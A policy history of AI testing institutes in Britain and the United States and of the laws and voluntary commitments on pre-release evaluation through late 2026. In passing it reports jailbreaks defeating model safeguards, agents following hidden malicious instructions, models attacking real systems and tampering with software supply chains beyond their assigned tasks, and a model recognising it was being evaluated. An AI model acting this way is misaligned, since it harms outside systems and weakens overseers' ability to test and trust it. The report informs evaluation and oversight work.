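When Hogarth arrived, the department responsible for AI had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The government had no good way to check what companies told it about their models, so the taskforce put recruitment first. It measured its progress by its staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which grew from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The team had 23 technical researchers by February and more than 30 by May. Some came from the companies whose models they would test, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey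 Irving from Google DeepMind.

The taskforce also brought in outside evaluators. ARC Evals and the software security firm Trail of Bits were among its first partners, and Apollo Research soon joined them. By February 2024 it was working with more than 20 organisations, including Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

These partners help explain how a new government body could start testing unreleased models within about eight months. The government's founding paper for the institute lists autonomous replication among the abilities to test, which shows the influence of ARC Evals.

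### Why testing suited a government without an AI law

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Hogarth later explained that regulating such a fast-moving technology too early or too broadly could damage innovation. But ministers also wanted to know what the technology could do and to have a say in how the world dealt with it, and testing offered both without an act of Parliament.

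The government's first scientific argument was that developers had no common standard for safety research. The companies that built the strongest models ran most of the evaluations of them, and nobody outside could verify the results. A public body would be free of commercial pressure, and its findings would help ministers decide later whether to regulate and what to regulate.

The government added that some tests need secret knowledge. If a model explains how to overcome a difficult step in making a nerve agent, somebody has to judge whether the explanation is right. The people best able to do so may work for the defence and security services, which cannot share what they know with a company or university. This is the best argument for a government institute, since METR or a university could run most of the other tests.

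The same paper gives the political reasons. The government hoped the institute would make Britain a global hub for safety research and give the country a larger stake in a strategically important technology. It also expected businesses and public services to adopt AI more readily if it was safer. Most leading developers were American, so Britain had few other ways to influence them.

The institute was also easy for companies to accept. The government promised that it would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The government also said that an evaluation was not a pass-or-fail test. These limits made scientific sense, because no test can show that a model is harmless, and they left companies with little to risk by taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both welcomed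 the institute.

In return, Britain gave up any guarantee of access to companies' systems. Leading companies had promised the taskforce "priority access" earlier in 2023, but the government could only say that it would seek the same access for the institute.

### The Bletchley summit

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Shortly beforehand, the government published a paper on the risks of AI that included previously classified information. The summit opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. Hogarth wrote that the aim was to base the discussion on evidence and to show that a government could build the skills to test these systems.

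Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI "poses significant risks". A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with nine leading AI companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and did not oblige a developer to hold back a model if a government disliked the results.

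The summit also commissioned a survey of the scientific evidence, modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the survey, and the British institute ran its secretariat. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part. The survey became the *International AI Safety Report*.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It kept the safety research and evaluations, while the department took back the work on public services and industry. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. The promise gave researchers a reason to leave well-paid jobs for an organisation that was only months old.

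AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested several publicly available models, which it identified by colour instead of name. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and the strength of the models' safeguards. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, worked against the models. AISI had also tested at least one frontier model before the model's release, but had not yet published those results.

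### Inspect, the shared testing software

In the same month, AISI released Inspect, the software it used for its own tests, for anyone to use and modify.

Inspect separates the parts of an evaluation that testers had often combined in a single program. In the password search that METR used in 2023, for example, a *dataset* would hold the instruction and the correct password. A *solver* would give the model its tools, pass its commands to a computer and return the output. A *scorer* would compare the model's answer with the correct password. The commands would run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a mistake cannot damage anything outside it.

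This design lets a tester switch models without rewriting the task. It also makes elicitation easier, because the tester can give the same model better tools and see whether it then succeeds. Inspect records every message and command, so other people can check whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because part of the test was broken.

Sharing the code also makes tests easier to repeat under the same conditions. Two institutes that run the same Inspect files with the same settings largely avoid the formatting differences that can distort scores, though the tests may still measure the wrong things.

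Inspect spread well beyond the British government. METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in January 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry's standard tool. Inspect has already given Britain some influence over how others test AI, which a company cannot take away by declining to cooperate, as it can with early access to a new model.

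### The American institute and the international network

The American government put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate companies, and industry was used to working with it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had just given NIST other work on AI testing. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had initially given its taskforce.

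The institute also recruited from the small group of people who had developed these tests. In April 2024, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center became the institute's head of AI safety. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to coordinate their tests, standards and research. AISI also wanted a wider network, partly to divide the work and partly to make it simpler for companies to deal with many countries. Developers would much rather have a single set of tests that many governments trust than a different set, with its own deadline, for each government.

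The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They began by jointly testing one of Meta's open models to compare their methods. An open model was convenient because every member could download it, so no company had to trust them with an unreleased model.

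### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes published joint results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both companies provided their models before release. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests and compared the results with those of other models.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
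|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Subjects tested | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development |
| Public cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 40 | 13 | 18 |
| Challenges solved by the best comparison model | 14 | 14 |

Claude solved one fewer challenge than the best comparison model, a difference too small to mean much. o1's lead of four challenges is better evidence of progress, though the test was still small. The challenges were also public, so solutions to some of them might have been in the models' training data.

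In the clearest result, testers got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and noted that other models had the same weakness. Anthropic did not have to fix the weakness in Claude before release, and the institutes did not tell it to.

The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. As a result, they could do little elicitation, so the models' failures are weaker evidence than their successes.

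The public also learned the results only after the models were on sale, four weeks later for Claude and about two weeks later for o1. The tests may have informed the companies before release, but outsiders could not use the reports to argue for a delay. The reports still showed that two governments could test a leading company's unreleased model and publish what they found.

### What each government kept in 2025

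The politics then changed quickly. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. But Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

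This statement seems contradictory but is partly true, because the institute had narrowed its work well before it changed its name. The founding paper of 2023 had committed the institute to testing for biased output, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy. In Hogarth's report of February 2024, "societal impacts" meant how people are affected by talking to AI and which tasks they use it for, with no mention of bias. The results published that May did not cover societal impacts. The new name therefore made official a choice the institute had largely made under the previous government.

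| Subject in the founding paper of 2023 | What the institute does in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help for attackers, such as cybercriminals | Still tests how far AI can assist cyberattacks |
| Societal impacts, including bias and effects on democracy | No longer focuses on bias, but studies how AI influences people and how society can become more resilient |
| Safety and security of the system | Still tests how well safeguards prevent misuse |
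| Loss of control, including deception and self-copying | Still tests for these, and also researches how to align and control AI |

The last row of the table tells us the most about motives. Britain kept and expanded its study of AI that escapes human control, which it could have dropped if it had wanted only to please Washington or catch criminals. The institute also survived a change of governing party in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives who had founded it. That is fairly good evidence that people in government valued the results, although staff, budgets and the wish for international prestige can also keep an institute open.

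The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It would look for "demonstrable" risks, and the published list included cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons but not loss of control. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American products abroad.

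CAISI's best-known evaluation that year concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It also reported that agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. These results were useful to anyone choosing a model, and they also supported the administration's message that other countries should buy American.

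The same evaluation measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. So the administration was still testing for political content, though the content that worried it had changed.

CAISI also kept testing American models. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Expert help in securing its products gives a company a practical reason to cooperate, whoever is in office. This cooperation doesn't show that either side still cared about the catastrophic risks that had led Christiano and others to start such tests.

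In December 2025 the international network followed its two largest members in removing "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. All three bodies continued to test models.

### AISI's money and tests in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now much larger than the team Hogarth started. It gives its budget as £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise the prime minister on AI.

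In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for its institute, almost twice the institute's current annual budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for tests of new systems, research and technical standards. The increase followed several security incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in incidents during testing, and that governments were under growing pressure to respond.

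Some models that had been asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation went on to attack real systems outside it. AISI responded with a new kind of test to see whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, would do the same. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the computers under attack, so GPT-6 Astra could not cause real harm. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt.

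The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. These included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. As in any propensity evaluation, the model may have suspected it was being tested.

AISI's hardest tests of ability have also become more realistic. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review. Its designers deliberately left no way in, so a model has to find a weakness that they did not plant. Both Astra models solved the test, again with their cyber safeguards switched off, so AISI can no longer use its hardest test to rule out this ability in the strongest models.

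### Seventeen days without access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would normally have expected to test such models first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with Britain until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

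The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in software that the American government uses. But holding models back also makes British testers' access depend on the American government's goodwill, and they could lose that access when their results would be useful to both countries.

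On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the American government. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days.

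In early 2025 the American administration had dismissed worries about safety, but by the time of the dispute it considered testing important enough to insist on going first. Its reason was national security, and the incidents of 2026 had made that reason much easier to defend. Britain learned from the dispute that it needed the goodwill of the American government as well as that of the companies.

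AISI has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model, and only legislation could give it that power. Even a law might not have settled this case. Britain could require testing before a model is sold there, but a company would then have to choose between a British rule and a request from its own government. It might release the model in Britain later.

### The debate over AISI's purpose

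By late 2026 people were asking whether a research body without legal powers was still enough. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build stronger agents. But Taylor also described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. If AISI became a regulator, it might gain a legal right to the access it needs, but it might also lose the informal cooperation that lets its staff learn how companies work and advise them before a decision.

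AISI's access to models is still voluntary, and the UK government has left open whether to change that. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective but should depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of private AI testers. AISI would develop Inspect further and help write the requirements for testers that work on critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. They also want AISI to research neglected subjects such as AI verification, which covers ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

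These are sensible uses of AISI's staff, and no foreign government could easily stop them. But they could not replace early access, because a certified private tester has the same difficulty as AISI if a developer refuses to share an unreleased model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff, and advising a new industry would take up much of those staff members' time.

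### The directors' letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the letter the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the parliamentary hearing at which Burnham read out two passages from it. In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Their main conclusion, in the second passage, was that on the current course AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain.

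The letter gives the head of government a judgement about the direction of the whole industry, whereas the reports on the 2024 joint tests compared scores on particular tasks and made no recommendations. AISI's founding paper gave it the mission of minimising surprise to Britain and humanity, and a warning like this is close to what its founders had in mind.

The letter is also relevant to whether testing before release is still the right method. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains that automated research could make models improve faster than people can measure their abilities, assess the risks and develop safeguards.

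*#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a second-hand summary of the letter on the German blog ai-monitor, describes two more problems. It reports that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester gets access, and never release some of them. It also reports that in 85% of AISI's test runs, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being evaluated, although the testers had tried to disguise this. If these reports are right, a test just before release comes too late for some risks, and good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

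Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI and called it a "global asset". He proposed four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and, on a voluntary basis, to the companies.

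## How did testing enter political commitments and law?

No law requires developers to give Britain's institute access to their models. Elsewhere, politicians tried to make some testing compulsory. They began in 2023 by asking companies for promises, and parts of those promises later became legal duties. The table lists the main instruments. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, which lawmakers use as a rough measure of its size.

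| Instrument | Who tests, and for what | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 15, red-team new models for biological, cyber and societal risks, among others | The public, in summary | Nothing specified |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations report their red-team tests, for example of help with biological weapons | The Department of Commerce | Nothing specified |
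| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies assess severe risks against thresholds they choose | The public in part, and home governments in more detail | The company adds safeguards or, in the extreme, does not develop or release the model |
| EU AI Act (2024) and its Code of Practice (2025) | Providers of models with "systemic risk" evaluate them. The code names weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | The EU's AI Office | The provider must reduce the risk, and the European Commission can fine it or restrict the model |
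| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of very large, expensive models test whether they could enable mass casualties or similar harm | Auditors and the state attorney general, with redacted copies for the public | The developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Large developers assess catastrophic risk and publish their methods | The public in summary, and the state's emergency office | The developer must follow its own published rules or face a fine of up to $1 million |
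| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | The public in summary, and a new state office | Much as in SB 53, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The government tests the cyber abilities of models that developers volunteer | The government, which may share its assessment with developers | Nothing specified |
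| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies set up internal controls, and an outside auditor checks them | A committee of each company's board | Nothing specified |

### Promises and a reporting duty in Washington

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would red-team new models before release, partly with outside experts, and publish reports on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined in September. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so it did not require companies to test the models they were already selling.

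The dangers on the list included a model's ability to copy itself. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for this, and OpenAI had published the result four months earlier. Few politicians would have thought of self-copying on their own, so its inclusion suggests that a very small group of researchers had influenced the White House.

President Biden went further that October with Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry, to make developers of the largest models report their red-team results. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it probably applied to no released model at first. A developer with an alarming result would have had to report it but could still have released the model.

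The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform, saying the order hindered innovation. Trump could rescind it without Congress and without showing that the reports had been useless. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for regular reporting, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded the order.

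### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 turned the if-then commitment into an international promise. The 16 companies that signed included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. Each promised to decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how it would test for it, and publish both before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below that level.

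On paper this is stricter than anything companies had promised the White House. But each company chose its own threshold, judged its own results, and faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Several signatories had still published no such policy when the Paris summit opened. Others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their first shortly before it, which suggests that a public deadline can have some effect even without a penalty.

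### How evaluation became a legal duty in Europe

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament later wanted to add some. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because they feared the rules would hurt European developers such as Mistral. The compromise gave developers of most general-purpose models fairly light duties and required evaluations only for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

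Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026, of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

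The Act says little about how to evaluate a model, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out the steps. A company that signs the Code divides each risk into tiers and states which tiers it would find unacceptable. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must send its evidence to the AI Office by the time it releases the model and, in most cases, also bring in outside evaluators.

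Much of the code resembles the policies that developers had already written for themselves. ARC Evals had hoped that regulators would adopt the procedures that worked, but European regulators adopted these before anyone knew how effective they were. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

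### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have gone further than any of these. In its final form, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

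A developer might get an ambiguous result from a biology test, as Anthropic later did. Under the White House commitments, it could publish a summary and release the model. Under SB 1047, it would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and a court could have examined that decision if the model later contributed to a disaster. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model just above the threshold. The testing methods of 2024 were a weak basis for deciding either way.

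OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that rules about national security should come from the federal government. People who worked on open models objected that anyone can download and retrain such a model, so its original developer might be held responsible for changes it never saw. Wiener amended the bill to pass responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining, but the original developer remained responsible for cheaper changes, such as removing a model's refusals.

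The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and so did Musk. In July Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce detailed precautions before any harm had occurred. It preferred to let companies choose their own precautions and be liable if these proved inadequate. Wiener then dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. In August Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it.

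Critics also accused Dan Hendrycks of helping to write a law that would create customers for his own company. Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind much of the work on "safetywashing", and the center's political arm was one of the bill's official sponsors. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it.) He was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, which sells AI safety and security testing and launched publicly in July 2024. He gave up his stake that month and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to show that their motives were equally pure.

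Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, judges that this remedied the conflict, but that the affair had arguably already lost the bill a lot of political support. That loss is hard to confirm, since both chambers passed SB 1047 by large majorities in late August, weeks after the accusation, and Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention the accusation in his veto message. The accusation also had no bearing on whether audits would make anyone safer, and the companies opposing the bill had far more money at stake. It was still fair to raise, because in such a small field the people who know how to test models are often the same people who want the law to require testing. Leicht expects opponents of regulation to keep pointing this out.

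Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that developers can know a model's training computation in advance and measure it easily, but can also plan a training run to stay just below a computation threshold. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and cheap further training can add new abilities. De Mooy concludes that computation is useful for deciding which models to examine, but does not establish which are dangerous.

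This was a good criticism of the threshold but a strange reason for a veto, because the veto left the large models without the duty as well. Newsom had also come under heavy pressure from an industry very important to California's economy, so he may not have given all of his reasons in the message.

### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended a policy built mainly on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a summary of the assessment for each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not ban risky releases, and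 the final version does not require audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 also makes a company's own framework enforceable. If a developer writes that it will delay a release after a certain test result and then releases the model anyway, the state can fine it. This gives some legal force to promises that used to depend on reputation, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The $1 million fine is also small for the companies with the strictest duties, since it is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, which must be above $500 million for those duties to apply.

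New York came closer to setting a real condition on release. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the bill close to California's law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California usually requires. Democrats controlled both states, so Republican opposition to regulation cannot be the only reason the release ban failed.

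### Why disclosure was easier to agree on than a pass mark

Leicht describes evaluations as a relatively inoffensive policy. They seem scientifically neutral, every political group can accept them in principle, and they place little burden on industry as long as the requirements stay modest. Like responsible scaling policies, they can appeal both to legislators who fear a catastrophe and to those who think there is no danger.

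A licence is different because it burdens developers even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so anyone who doubts the risk has a reason to vote against it from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023, and senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that September, but Congress did not create it. Liability rules met similar resistance in Europe, where the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed directive on harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

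There is also a scientific obstacle, because lawmakers can't make a release depend on a test unless they agree on what the result means. Leicht calls this difficulty a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. If a model deceives its overseers in a test after receiving a strongly worded goal, people who were already worried see a model that can deceive, while sceptics see one that did what the testers had set it up to do. Both readings are defensible, so the two sides are unlikely to agree on a score above which a model must stay off the market.

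These two explanations are hard to separate. Better tests might have made a pass mark easier to defend, but companies would still have objected to the cost, and competition with China would still have made American politicians reluctant to delay a release. Leicht also warns that agreement on testing alone can do harm. Each time a developer publishes a worrying result and then releases the model as planned, people get more used to ignoring such results. If the model then causes no damage, opponents of regulation can cite that as a reason to disregard the next warning.

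### A voluntary review backed by export controls

The Trump administration returned to testing in 2026 because of cyberattacks. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The administration later produced a weaker version of the order.

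Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

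The government's actions soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". That same month, it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic, and De Mooy writes that the export control order led to a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This restricted release lasted two weeks. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the administration had earlier dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed to judge them.

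The order is a licensing system in practice, according to both the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (FAI, 2026) and the liberal Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers that want to comply also have trouble finding out how, because the administration finalised its framework in August and kept it secret. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

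De Mooy accepts that some of the tests should stay classified, since an attacker could learn from them. But export rules for encryption long had public thresholds, such as key length, even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI and setting a fixed time limit, after which a developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. De Mooy also proposes written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal.

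### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during supposedly controlled tests. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes growing calls for regulation in response.

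Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but they did not sign.

The accord is less than 400 words long. The companies promise "robust internal controls" on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and promise to stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and a committee of the board reviews their reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

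The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company does |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Forms an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hires an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announces a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
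| 31 January 2027 | Has minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish and no penalty for a company that fails an audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Musk, who had signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that an audit would not prevent further hacking incidents, though he thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing.

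According to the accord's last paragraph, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Congress had not managed to do so. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the day of the signing, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

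### Does release depend on a test result anywhere?

Around the time OpenAI released o1, Leicht wrote that no jurisdiction required new models to reach specific evaluation results before release. This is still true of American and European law on catastrophic risks. The EU comes closest, because a company that signs the Code of Practice may not go ahead with a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. But the company sets the limit and judges the evidence, and it does not need the AI Office's approval first. The Commission can later order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

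China has had something like a pass mark for chatbots since 2024, though it mainly concerns political and other forbidden content. Companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and a technical standard sets out the tests they should run. In one, the chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought not to answer. In another, at least 90% of its answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions should be acceptable. A chatbot could pass these tests and still be very good at finding flaws in software. Even so, China's example shows that a government can tie release to a score when it has decided what to measure and developers cannot easily refuse.

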